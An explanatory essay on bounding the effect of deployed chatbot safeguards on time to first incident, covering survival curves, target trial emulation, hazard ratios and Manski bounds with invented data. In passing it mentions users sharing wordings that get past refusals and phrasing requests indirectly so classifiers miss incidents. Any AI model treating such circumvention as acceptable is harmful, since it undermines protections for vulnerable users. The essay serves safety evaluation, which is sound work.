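# Bounding how much a deployed AI safeguard delays the first incident when users choose whether to have it

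## Why a plain comparison of users with and without the safeguard misleads

A safeguard is anything the provider of a deployed AI system adds to make harm rarer, such as a stricter refusal policy, a filter on sensitive topics, or an alert to a relative. One way to judge a safeguard is to compare how long users with and without it go before something bad happens, using methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. These methods work well in an experiment that assigns the safeguard at random. Outside an experiment, users or the provider's rules decide who gets it, and the users who do may differ from the rest in ways that the logs do not record. The provider then cannot narrow the effect to a single number, but it can still work out which effects are consistent with its data and with assumptions it is willing to defend. Statisticians call this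 partial identification.

In an invented example, a provider introduces a stricter refusal policy and follows 100,000 users for 90 days. It decides in advance which logged event counts as an incident, and records the time of only the first incident for each user. Adopters are the 40,000 users who have the safeguard, whether they chose it or a rule gave it to them. Of these, 400 (1.0%) have an incident, compared with 1,200 (2.0%) of the 60,000 non-adopters.

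By day 90, 99.0% of adopters are still free of incidents, against 98.0% of non-adopters, so adopters have half the risk. The raw difference is +0.010, where a positive number favours the safeguard. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since with groups this large the 95% margin of error is only about 0.0015 either way. But even if these figures are correct, the safeguard could be useless, or much more effective than they suggest.

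### Two times for every user, one of them unseen

Each user has two possible times to first incident, T(1) with the safeguard and T(0) without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and both are counted from a starting moment called time zero. Suppose a user who adopts the safeguard has a first incident on day 50, so T(1) is 50. If T(0) is 20, the safeguard delayed the incident by 30 days. If T(0) is also 50, the safeguard had no effect, and if T(0) is more than 90, it made the incident happen sooner. Better logging can't show which of these is true, because T(0) is never observed for a user who has the safeguard.

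A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of users still without an incident at time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The provider wants to know two curves, S1(t) for a world in which all 100,000 users have the safeguard and S0(t) for a world in which none do. The safeguard's effect at time t is the survival difference, S1(t) minus S0(t). The whole curves matter because a safeguard can delay incidents without preventing them. If it pushed incidents from day 20 to day 80, the curves would be far apart in between and meet again by day 90.

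The logs contain T(1) for the 40,000 adopters and T(0) for the 60,000 non-adopters. Some of these times are censored, meaning that the record ends before an incident and the provider knows only that any incident comes later. This happens when a user closes the account early, for example on day 30, or has had no incident when observation stops for everyone on day 90. For now, we assume that nobody leaves early, so the day-90 shares are complete.

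If the safeguard were assigned at random, users with it and users without it would each be a representative sample of all users, and the raw difference between the groups would estimate the survival difference. When users choose for themselves, the provider can estimate each user's probability of adopting from recorded data. Suppose half the accounts are old and half are new, and the probability is 0.6 for old accounts and 0.2 for new ones, which averages to the 0.4 in the data. Comparing old accounts with old and new with new then removes the distortion caused by account age.

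A plain comparison of users with and without the safeguard doesn't account for hidden selection, meaning unrecorded differences between adopters and non-adopters that also affect incidents. For example, the comparison is biased if users adopt the safeguard because they are cautious, since caution also affects incidents. If some users adopt it because they happen to read settings pages, that doesn't bias the comparison as long as reading those pages has no bearing on incidents.

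### The same logs from three different safeguards

The raw difference splits exactly into two parts:

raw difference = effect on adopters + gap that would have existed anyway

The "gap that would have existed anyway" is the difference between the two groups' incident-free shares if nobody had the safeguard. The logs show only the sum of this gap and the safeguard's effect.

Suppose users are either high-risk or low-risk, and the data don't record which. Without the safeguard, high-risk users have a 5.5% chance of an incident within 90 days and low-risk users have a 0.5% chance. If 30% of non-adopters are high-risk, those 18,000 users produce 990 incidents and the other 42,000 produce 210, which matches the 1,200 in the data. The adopters' 400 incidents could then arise in several ways, depending on how many adopters are high-risk.

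| What the safeguard does to each user's 90-day risk | High-risk share of adopters | Effect on adopters | Gap that existed anyway | Survival difference, all users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | +0.010 | 0 |
| Cuts it by two thirds | 50% | +0.020 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Doubles it | 0% | −0.005 | +0.015 | −0.014 |

If the safeguard does nothing, the 400 incidents among adopters come from 4,000 high-risk users, who produce 220, and 36,000 others, who produce 180. An ordinary difference in adoption, about 18% of high-risk users against 46% of the rest, then accounts for the whole apparent benefit. If half the adopters are high-risk, adopters would have had 1,200 incidents without the safeguard and had 400 with it, so the raw comparison understates a very effective policy. The harmful case is less likely for a refusal policy, though some users might respond to a refusal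 by pressing harder. All these safeguards leave the same four counts in the logs.

### How users come to have a safeguard

Selection occurs in both directions in real deployments. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, for example, is optional. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate one other adult. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and then its trained reviewers find that the user has discussed self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. The feature becomes active only if the nominee accepts within a week, and either person can end the arrangement later. Adopters are therefore users who opened the settings, had someone to nominate, and nominated someone who accepted.

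OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection is among the most important protections against suicide. This supports building the feature, but it also makes a comparison between its users and everybody else unreliable, because people with someone to nominate would probably have had fewer incidents even without the feature. People who have already been through a crisis have more reason to enrol, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. OpenAI published no figures on who enrols, so we can only guess which effect is larger.

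Families choose whether to use parental controls. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, Torney and Radesky argued from experience with social media that such controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. If they are right, the teenagers with linked accounts come from a minority of households, quite possibly the more attentive ones.

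The limits that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 select for riskier users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will answer more conservatively on information that could be misused. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat that shows a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Users come under these limits because they already looked dangerous. Their incident rate could easily exceed everyone else's even if the limits work well, for the same reason that people in hospital die more often than people at home.

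With a rule of this kind, the provider can store the flag and whatever triggered it, so part of the selection can be observed. Outsiders cannot observe that part, since Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI did not define the warning signs. But if every flagged user gets the stricter answers, even the provider has no flagged users without them to use as a comparison.

Selection on past behaviour can also affect safeguards that look universal. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media, describes tests of the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no alert came. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. All of the accounts nominally had the safeguard, but it seems to have operated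 only for those with a worrying history, and a log that marks every linked account as an adopter would not record this difference.

Age-based protections mix the two directions. ChatGPT applies them when a model estimates that an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model's inputs include the account's age, the times of day it is used, usage patterns and the user's stated age, and OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation as an input. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has placed users it predicts are under 18 in a dedicated teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Several of these inputs are plausibly related to incident risk directly. For example, someone who talks about distressing subjects at three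 in the morning may differ in risk from someone of the same age who asks about homework at four in the afternoon.

Users' choices, as well as the model's age prediction, affect who gets the teen version. An adult wrongly placed in it can leave by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI stops running the prediction on that account. Adults who want violent role play have more reason to do this than adults who never notice the restriction, so those who stay are probably calmer. Teenagers who sign up as adults may escape the protections. In repeated tests over many days, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that adult-registered accounts never switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A plain comparison would count such teenagers as adults without the safeguard.

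### Why a randomised test is often missing

Random assignment would remove these problems, and a large enough trial is feasible, but it would mean withholding the safeguard from some users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 2.0% to 1.0%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 2,300 users in each group. The provider would expect about 46 incidents in the group without the safeguard, and if the safeguard works as hoped, it would have prevented about 23 of them.

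The objection to a randomised test is stronger for refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that randomising a refusal policy requires the provider to comply deliberately with risky requests that the policy would have refused. The provider cannot make the test safer by leaving those requests out, because they are the only ones on which the two policies differ.

Many companies could not run the randomised test even if they were willing. Companion apps, role-play platforms and customer-service bots often rent a model through a provider's interface and, as Kireyev observes, cannot adjust when it refuses. They could send some users to a different provider's model, but then capability, style, speed and cost would change along with the refusals. Questions about a model that a company has since withdrawn have to rest on old logs, because nobody can randomise past use. Kireyev gets round these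 obstacles by exploiting the fact that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly the same prompt, but the study measures whether users keep chatting, not whether they come to harm.

Experiments are still possible for some safeguards. OpenAI could randomly choose which adults are the first to see an invitation to set up Trusted Contact, while keeping the feature available to anyone who looked for it. That would measure the effect of the invitation directly, but the effect of the feature only indirectly. A gradual rollout would also work if its order were random. Kireyev still prefers a randomised test for effects on the whole population wherever one is available, and that seems right. The methods for logged data are for cases where no such test is possible.

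### What providers and outsiders have measured so far

Most of the published evidence on these safeguards doesn't measure the time to a user's first incident. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry earlier warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The tests counted how often the model gave the intended response in conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. They are decent evidence that the model behaves more as OpenAI intends, but they don't measure how much longer real users go without an incident, which depends on what people do after reading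 the response.

The Youth AI Safety Institute also studied responses. It tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version, using the same kinds of accounts and the same plan each time. Because the testers chose what to type, differences between real users could not distort the comparison. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought warranted, and the institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. The test did not follow real users, so it cannot provide survival curves.

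On launch day, Torney and Radesky had not yet been able to test the teen version, but they listed what they wanted to know before anybody trusted the new protections. They asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts, how long notifications take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. The invented provider needs much of this information for its own analysis. The number of linked accounts is a count of adopters, and the detection rate indicates how many teenagers go undetected among the non-adopters.

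OpenAI has published one count of real events, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a rate or a trend. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts with automated flags, followed by human review and a judgement that a threat is imminent and credible. Even a trend would therefore be hard to interpret, because better detection would raise the count even if users behaved the same. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027 but, according to Rijo, has not committed to particular metrics.

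To make the comparison in the invented data, a provider needs at least four numbers: how many users have the safeguard, how many do not, and how many in each group have an incident. OpenAI's announcements of Trusted Contact and age prediction contain none of these. OpenAI could presumably count all four, but it would then face the same problem as the invented provider.

### Bounds in place of a single estimate

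A more elaborate regression does not solve that problem. The standard one for this kind of data, the Cox model, usually assumes that the safeguard multiplies the incident rate by the same factor at all times (proportional hazards). A refusal policy that users learn to bypass after a month would violate this assumption. Even where the assumption holds, the model adjusts only for what the provider recorded. Two older lines of work in statistics and economics offer methods for finding what the data can still rule out despite hidden selection.

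The economist Charles Manski lets the unobserved outcomes take any possible value and reports the lowest and highest effects that result. This range requires no assumption about why users adopted the safeguard. It is usually wide, but a defensible assumption about the direction of selection can narrow it.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum considers two users who match on everything recorded, and supposes that something unrecorded still made one more likely to have the safeguard. His method finds how large that difference in odds must be before the data no longer rule out zero effect. The provider still has to judge whether hidden selection that strong is plausible among its users.

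## Defining the incident, the starting point and the effect before any bounding

Manski's and Rosenbaum's methods address hidden selection and assume the rest of the analysis is correct. If the provider measures time from the wrong day, or is more likely to notice incidents in one group than in the other, these methods will bound the wrong quantity. Such errors could produce the invented provider's 1.0% and 2.0% even if the safeguard were useless and there were no hidden selection.

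### Choosing the event and who labels it

An incident should be an event that can happen to a user with or without the safeguard, and that the provider is equally likely to notice in both cases. A stricter refusal policy almost by definition reduces the number of times the model answers a request it should have refused, so comparing those counts would show little more than that the policy is on. An event closer to the harm is better, such as a trained reviewer confirming that a user has described a plan to hurt someone. However, such events are rarer and are logged only if something flags the conversation first.

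Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that counts in public incident databases depend on the scale of deployment, reporting delays and media attention as well as the true rate of harm. For self-driving cars, they compared one database with the reports that California requires. The phases of risk they inferred from the database agreed with the mandatory reports at close to chance level, with a kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A provider's own logs don't depend on the press, but they contain only what its detectors catch.

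With 100,000 users, a classifier has to do most of the labelling, and its mistakes matter more when incidents are rare. Suppose 1.0% of adopters and 2.0% of non-adopters truly have an incident, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the users who had none. It would flag about 1.8% of adopters and 2.6% of non-adopters. The difference shrinks from 0.010 to 0.008, and adopters appear to have 70% of the non-adopters' risk instead of half, even though the classifier is equally inaccurate in both groups. If it made more mistakes in one group, it could show an effect where none exists.

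Human reviewers can check a sample of the labels. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) had a language model sort about 14,000 written rationales into categories. Two of the researchers audited 200 of these and agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.83. A provider's audit should cover both adopters and non-adopters, with reviewers who can't see which group a case comes from. If the provider updates its classifier on day 60, it should rerun the new version over the earlier logs, or the definition of an incident will change at that point.

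### Accounts, people and conversations

The safeguard is usually applied to an account, the harm happens to a person, and the logs are divided into conversations. Conversations are a poor unit of analysis because the safeguard can change how many there are. A user who meets a refusal may open three new chats to try again, and each chat without an incident lowers the incident rate per conversation.

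Accounts are better, but one person can have more than one. If someone turns on the safeguard in one account and then has an incident in another without it, the logs will contain an adopter with no incident and a non-adopter with one. Both errors favour the safeguard. The provider should link accounts that seem to belong to the same person, as far as its privacy rules allow, and report how many it could not link. In the invented data, a user is a person with all of their accounts.

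### Where the clock starts

Suppose the safeguard does nothing and every user has a 2.0% risk over 90 days, at a constant rate. About 40,400 users switch the safeguard on at day 45. Roughly 400 of them have already had a first incident, and the provider drops them, reasoning that a safeguard switched on at day 45 can't have failed on day 20. The remaining 40,000 can have a first incident only in the second 45 days, and about 400 do. If the provider still counts their time from day 0, it gets exactly the invented data.

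| How the provider counts | With the safeguard | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups from day 0 to day 90 | 402 of 40,000 (1.0%) | 1,200 of 60,000 (2.0%) |
| Both groups from day 45 to day 90, leaving out anyone with an earlier incident | 402 of 40,000 (1.0%) | 597 of 59,397 (1.0%) |

Epidemiologists call the first 45 days immortal time, because nobody who had an incident then could end up in the adopter group. Dropping the 400 early incidents makes the useless safeguard look effective. If the provider instead counts those users as non-adopters, because they had no safeguard at the time, the non-adopters' share rises to about 2.7% and the safeguard looks even more effective.

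*Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes the same error with aspirin. If researchers count as aspirin users only people who filled three prescriptions, and that takes a year, everyone they count has survived at least a year. Aspirin would then appear to reduce deaths even if it did nothing.

The error is common and can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. It also describes a reanalysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, in which treated patients appeared to have 0.56 times the event rate of other patients when immortal time was left in. After correction, the ratio was 1.12, and the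 confidence interval included no effect.

The provider can correct this by describing the randomised trial it would have liked to run and arranging the logs to match, which epidemiologists call target trial emulation. In a trial, researchers check eligibility, assign the treatment and start counting at the same moment. Here that moment is day 45, when some users who have had no incident switch the safeguard on and others do not. Both groups have a 1.0% risk over the next 45 days, so the false benefit disappears.

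Users switch a safeguard on at different times, so the provider can emulate a series of trials. Each Monday it takes everyone who has not yet had the safeguard or an incident, puts those who switch it on that day in one group and the rest in the other, and follows both groups for 90 days. The same person can appear in many trials, so the margin of error has to allow for the repetition.

Some safeguards also take time to set up. A nominee for Trusted Contact has a week to accept, and it isn't obvious which group should get an incident on day 3 of that week. Hernán and colleagues make two copies of each user and assign one to the strategy "set it up within a week" and the other to "never set it up". The analyst stops following a copy once the user's behaviour contradicts its strategy. The incident on day 3 then counts against both strategies. Stopping early removes some kinds of user more than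 others, so the analyst must reweight those who remain, and can do so only with what the provider recorded.

A provider can also make the opposite mistake and start measuring time too late. If it includes people who have had the safeguard for months, it leaves out those who had an incident soon after adopting it. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy and heart disease. An observational study that compared current users with non-users suggested that the therapy was protective, but a later trial found that it raised the risk. Other researchers reanalyzed the same observational data, comparing women who were starting the therapy with women who were not, and found an increase similar to the trial's.

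*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, expresses "cautious optimism" about observational evidence and finds emulations most useful when they match the trial closely. But aligning the start of follow-up does not remove hidden selection, because users who switch the safeguard on at day 45 may still be more cautious than those who leave it off.

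### Starting with the safeguard or keeping it

Users can turn many safeguards off, so the provider has to decide whether to estimate the effect of starting with the safeguard or of keeping it on. Suppose a safeguard lowers a user's risk from 2.0% to 1.0% while it is on, and half of all users, no riskier than the rest, turn it off on the first day. Keeping it on lowers the risk by one percentage point, but starting with it lowers the average risk by half a point.

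The effect of starting the safeguard is easier to study because it depends only on who had it at time zero. To study the effect of keeping it, the provider would stop following adopters when they switch it off and non-adopters when they switch it on. But people may turn off a refusal policy because they are about to ask for something it would refuse. The record would then end just before the incident, and each change of setting would introduce hidden selection again.

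The hypothetical provider chooses to estimate the effect of starting the safeguard. S1(t) therefore describes what would happen if everyone had the safeguard at time zero and could turn it off later. A provider that plans to make the safeguard compulsory would want a different curve, and its logs of voluntary use would be weaker evidence about that curve.

### The horizon and the size of the delay

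The provider must also choose how long to follow users, and should do so before seeing the curves. Otherwise it could pick the day when they happen to be furthest apart. The follow-up period should be long enough for a postponed incident to show up and short enough that most users can have a complete record, though users who leave early are a separate problem. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item checklist from 2025 that requires researchers to state the eligibility rules, the strategies they compare, the start and end of follow-up, the outcome and the analysis plan. A provider could fill in most of it before extracting any data.

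The survival difference measures how many more users would still be free of incidents at the chosen horizon with the safeguard, but not how long it delayed the incidents that still happened.

Restricted mean survival time measures that delay. It is the average number of incident-free days per user up to the horizon, with a user who has no incident by day 90 counting as 90 days. On a graph it is the area under the survival curve. Hu and Westling (2025), in *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes*, define the difference as

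average of min(T(1), t) − average of min(T(0), t)

where t is the horizon. This equals the area between the two survival curves.

In the invented data, if incidents occur at a steady rate, adopters average about 0.45 more incident-free days than non-adopters. The difference is small because it is averaged over everyone, including the 98% or more who had no incident. Across 100,000 users, it would total 45,000 days. If a safeguard only delayed incidents from day 20 to day 80, the survival difference at day 90 would be zero, but with a 2.0% risk the difference in restricted mean survival time would be 1.2 days per user. A provider that cares about delay should report both differences.

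### Why the effect is not a hazard ratio

Most survival studies report a hazard ratio instead. The hazard at a given time is the rate of incidents among users who have not yet had one, and the hazard ratio is the hazard with the safeguard divided by the hazard without it. This ratio can change even when the safeguard's effect on each person does not, so a ratio of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the safeguard halves the risk.

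Suppose half of all users have no risk of an incident and the other half have a 0.4 probability of one each month, which the safeguard cuts to 0.2. The provider assigns the safeguard at random, so there is no selection.

| Month | Hazard without | Hazard with | Hazard ratio | Survival difference at month's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.089 | 0.59 | 0.140 |
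| 3 | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.74 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.95 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 1.27 | 0.125 |

The ratio changes over time because at-risk users without the safeguard have their incidents sooner and drop out of the comparison. By the start of month 3, at-risk users make up 26% of the incident-free users without the safeguard and 39% of those with it. The safeguard still halves every at-risk user's monthly risk in month 5, but by then it appears to do harm.

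The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this argument in a 2010 commentary, *The hazards of hazard ratios*. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen worked it out formally in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (2018 preprint, published in 2020). At any time after the start, the hazard ratio compares people who would survive that long with treatment against people who would survive that long without it, and these are different people. In their simulated trial of 20,000 participants, the ratio was 0.51 in the first period and 1.03 in the second, which made the treatment appear to stop working. Among participants with the same underlying frailty, the true ratio stayed between 0.33 and 0.80.

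Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, argue that a hazard ratio is still a legitimate causal effect on a population, as long as nobody reads it as an effect on each individual. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, think the drift is usually modest. In their simulations, a truly harmful treatment looked protective in some years only when an unrecorded trait raised the risk by an implausible factor of 20 or more. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, the bias in the yearly ratios never exceeded 18% on the logarithmic scale, even with a trait that raised the risk tenfold.

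Abrahamowicz and colleagues' point applies to the invented provider, whose incidents are rare. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk for all the non-adopters described earlier, 30% of whom have a 5.5% risk over 90 days and the rest a 0.5% risk. The ratio would be 0.50 in the first 90 days and about 0.51 in the next 90. Drift of this kind is therefore not a strong reason for this provider to avoid hazard ratios.

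There are better reasons to use the survival difference instead of the hazard ratio. Bartlett and colleagues note that when the true ratio changes over time, a Cox model with a single ratio estimates a weighted average that depends on when people's records end. Two providers with identical users and safeguards could get different answers because one followed its users for longer. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, add that the ratio for a whole population can lie outside the range of the ratios for its subgroups. The survival difference for the whole population is always the average of the subgroup differences, weighted by subgroup size.

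The survival difference is also much easier to bound than the hazard ratio. An unseen incident-free share must lie between 0 and 1, so the difference must lie between −1 and +1 whatever the hidden selection, while a hazard ratio has no upper limit. The hazard ratio on day 60 also depends on which users would have lasted to day 60 with the safeguard and which would have lasted without it, and the provider has no data on one of those two outcomes for each user. The survival difference still depends on the horizon. In the table above, it peaks in month 3 and then shrinks because at-risk users with the safeguard eventually have incidents too.

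### Time-to-event tests on language models

Researchers have begun to use survival analysis on language models, with a failure by the model as the event. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, asked nine models 700 questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, and then challenged the model up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" The event was the first wrong answer. The data covered 36,951 conversation turns.

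Li and colleagues found that the proportional hazards assumption failed for some influences but not clearly for others. The effect of an abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next varied over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the fuller one), as did the differences between language models in how they reacted to such changes (p = 0.003). The total change accumulated since the start showed no clear violation (p = 0.156 and 0.089). Statistical models that do not assume proportional hazards predicted survival much more accurately, with an average error score of about 0.18, against 0.34 for the Cox models.

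Li and colleagues also conclude that accumulated change protects a model from failing, but there is some reason to doubt this. The total grows with every turn, so a conversation that lasts eight turns has more time to build it up than one that fails on the second. Some of their statistical models use summaries of whole conversations, and this difference in length alone could make accumulation look protective in those models, just as 45 incident-free days made the useless safeguard look better than it was. Their Cox models are less prone to this problem because they update the total each turn. But Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed earlier than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with protection.

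Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 episodes with agents from eight model families. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the episode or hold out for a larger one. About 82% held out to the end, and the restricted mean survival time was 16.47 steps. They modeled each experimental condition as shifting the log-odds of giving in by the same amount at every step, an assumption similar to proportional hazards. That may be too simple, because the agents' stated reasons for giving in changed as the episode went on. Impulse accounted for 43% of early failures but only 16% of late ones.

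Both studies are controlled tests in which researchers, rather than users, set the conditions, so hidden selection of users could not arise. Bogdanov and colleagues say their setting is not a proxy for full deployment. The tests suggest that influences on failure can change within a few turns, which is a reason not to assume a constant hazard ratio over 90 days of real use.

### Changes in what the provider detects

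Suppose the safeguard prevents nothing, and 2.0% of users in each group have an incident. After a few refusals, adopters learn to phrase their requests indirectly, and the provider's classifier now misses half of their incidents. The recorded rates are then 1.0% for adopters and 2.0% for non-adopters, the same as in the invented data. A safeguard that brings extra human review could instead raise the adopters' recorded rate, since reviewers who read more of their conversations will confirm more incidents.

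Bounds on hidden selection allow for times that nobody could observe, such as an adopter's time to incident without the safeguard, but they don't correct errors in the logged times. Even a randomised trial would give the wrong answer if it relied on the same logs. Target trial emulation doesn't help either, and Hansford and colleagues list measurement error among the problems it does not directly address.

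The provider can look for missed incidents by auditing users with no logged incident. In this example, 400 of the 39,600 such adopters had one. A random sample of 2,000 of these adopters would contain about 20 missed incidents, while a sample of 2,000 non-adopters with no logged incident would contain none. But reviewers can find only what is in the logs. If refusals lead users to switch to another company's chatbot and the incident happens there, the provider needs outside information, such as a survey or a link to public records.

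### Users who affect one another

T(1) and T(0) make sense for a single user only if that user's outcome doesn't depend on who else has the safeguard. Statisticians call such dependence interference. Hu and Westling assume there is none, as most such analyses do, but it is easy to imagine among chatbot users. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the refusals can post it online, where people who would never have found it themselves can use it. Someone with the safeguard can also ask a friend without it to ask the chatbot for them.

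Interference matters most for S1(t), which describes a world in which everyone has the safeguard, while the logs come from a world in which 40% of users do. Suppose that at 40% coverage the safeguard halves adopters' risk from 2.0% to 1.0%, because few people look for a workaround. If everyone had it, many more would look, somebody would publish one, and the risk might return to 2.0%. S1(90) would then be 0.98, but the incident-free share among adopters in the logs is 0.99. A method that uses 0.99 for full coverage would start from the wrong number, so its bounds would not be guaranteed to contain the true value.

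One remedy is to compare groups whose members mostly influence one another, such as schools, companies or language communities, and whose coverage differs. This leaves far fewer independent units than 100,000 users, and a workaround posted in public can still spread between groups. The provider can also narrow its claim to the effect of giving one more person the safeguard while coverage stays near 40%. That would help a user decide whether to switch it on, but not help a provider decide whether to impose it on everyone.

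## Computing Manski's worst-case bounds on the survival difference

Both survival curves describe all 100,000 users, but the provider has data on only the 40,000 adopters for S1(90), the incident-free share if everyone had the safeguard, and only the 60,000 non-adopters for S0(90). To get worst-case bounds, it fills in the missing users' outcomes with the lowest and then the highest possible value.

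The method comes from *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski 1988), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1989. It mainly concerned surveys in which some people's answers are missing. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski 1990) extended the approach to comparisons between treatments.

*Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) points out that standard Manski bounds treat the choice of treatment as the only reason an outcome is missing, though censoring can be another. The calculations here assume no censoring, so every user has a complete 90-day record.

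### The bounds at day 90

Let p be the adopters' share of all users, A(t) the share of adopters still without an incident at time t, and N(t) the same share for non-adopters. The logs contain all three. They do not contain U1(t), the share of non-adopters who would be incident-free if they had the safeguard, or U0(t), the share of adopters who would be incident-free without it. Each survival curve is a weighted average of a known share and an unknown one:

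S1(t) = p × A(t) + (1 − p) × U1(t)

S0(t) = (1 − p) × N(t) + p × U0(t)

The unknown shares must lie between 0 and 1, so

p × A(t) ≤ S1(t) ≤ p × A(t) + (1 − p)

(1 − p) × N(t) ≤ S0(t) ≤ (1 − p) × N(t) + p

In the invented data, p is 0.4, A(90) is 0.99 and N(90) is 0.98. S1(90) is therefore at least 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396 and at most 0.996. S0(90) is at least 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588 and at most 0.988.

The survival difference is lowest when S1 is at its minimum and S0 is at its maximum, which gives 0.396 − 0.988 = −0.592. The opposite combination gives the highest value, 0.996 − 0.588 = +0.408. Both combinations are possible because U1 concerns non-adopters and U0 concerns adopters, so the value of one does not restrict the other. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that the logs are consistent with every value from −0.592 to +0.408 and with no value outside that range.

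### Why the width is 1 and zero is always inside

The bounds on S1 are 1 − p apart, and the bounds on S0 are p apart. These widths add up, so the interval for the difference has width 1 for any data set. Without data, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to +1, so the logs halve the possible range. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, derives this result and adds that the interval "necessarily covers zero".

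By day 90, a safeguard may have prevented a user's incident, caused one, or made no difference. Each user's record rules out one of these possibilities.

| Users in the logs | Number | What the safeguard does, or would do, for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopters without an incident | 39,600 | Prevents an incident, or nothing |
| Non-adopters with an incident | 1,200 | Prevents an incident, or nothing |
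| Adopters with an incident | 400 | Causes an incident, or nothing |
| Non-adopters without an incident | 58,800 | Causes an incident, or nothing |

The survival difference is highest if the safeguard prevents an incident for everyone in the first two rows. They make up 40,800 of the 100,000 users, so the upper bound is +0.408. The difference is lowest if the safeguard causes an incident for all 59,200 users in the last two rows, which gives a lower bound of −0.592. The four rows include every user exactly once, so the bounds are always 1 apart.

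The interval in every row includes zero, as it would for any logs, so these bounds alone can never show that a safeguard works. Even if every non-adopter had an incident and no adopter did, the interval would run from 0 to +1.

### Why more data and recorded covariates do not help

A larger sample would not narrow the interval. With ten million users and the same percentages, the margin of error would shrink, but the interval would still run from −0.592 to +0.408. Manski distinguishes statistical problems, which go away as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even in a sample of unlimited size.

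Recorded covariates, such as account age, don't narrow the bounds either. Suppose the groups of old and new accounts from earlier have 50,000 users each, with adoption rates of 60% and 20%. Suppose also that the 400 incidents among adopters include 240 on old accounts and 160 on new ones, and that the 1,200 among non-adopters include 300 on old accounts and 900 on new ones.

| Accounts | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
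| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | −0.399 | +0.601 | 1 |
| New | −0.785 | +0.215 | 1 |
| Average of the two | −0.592 | +0.408 | 1 |

The average is the same interval the provider had before it looked at account age. Comparing accounts of the same age helps only if the adopters and non-adopters among them are otherwise alike, and worst-case bounds don't assume this. A non-adopter with an old account could still have had any outcome with the safeguard. Account age or any other record can narrow the bounds only if the provider adds an assumption that connects one group's outcomes to another's, as it can with randomised invitations.

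### Extending the bounds to the whole curve

The provider can repeat the calculation for any day. If 133 adopters and 400 non-adopters have had an incident by day 30, the survival difference on that day is between −0.597 and +0.403. Doing this for every day produces a band around each survival curve and around the difference.

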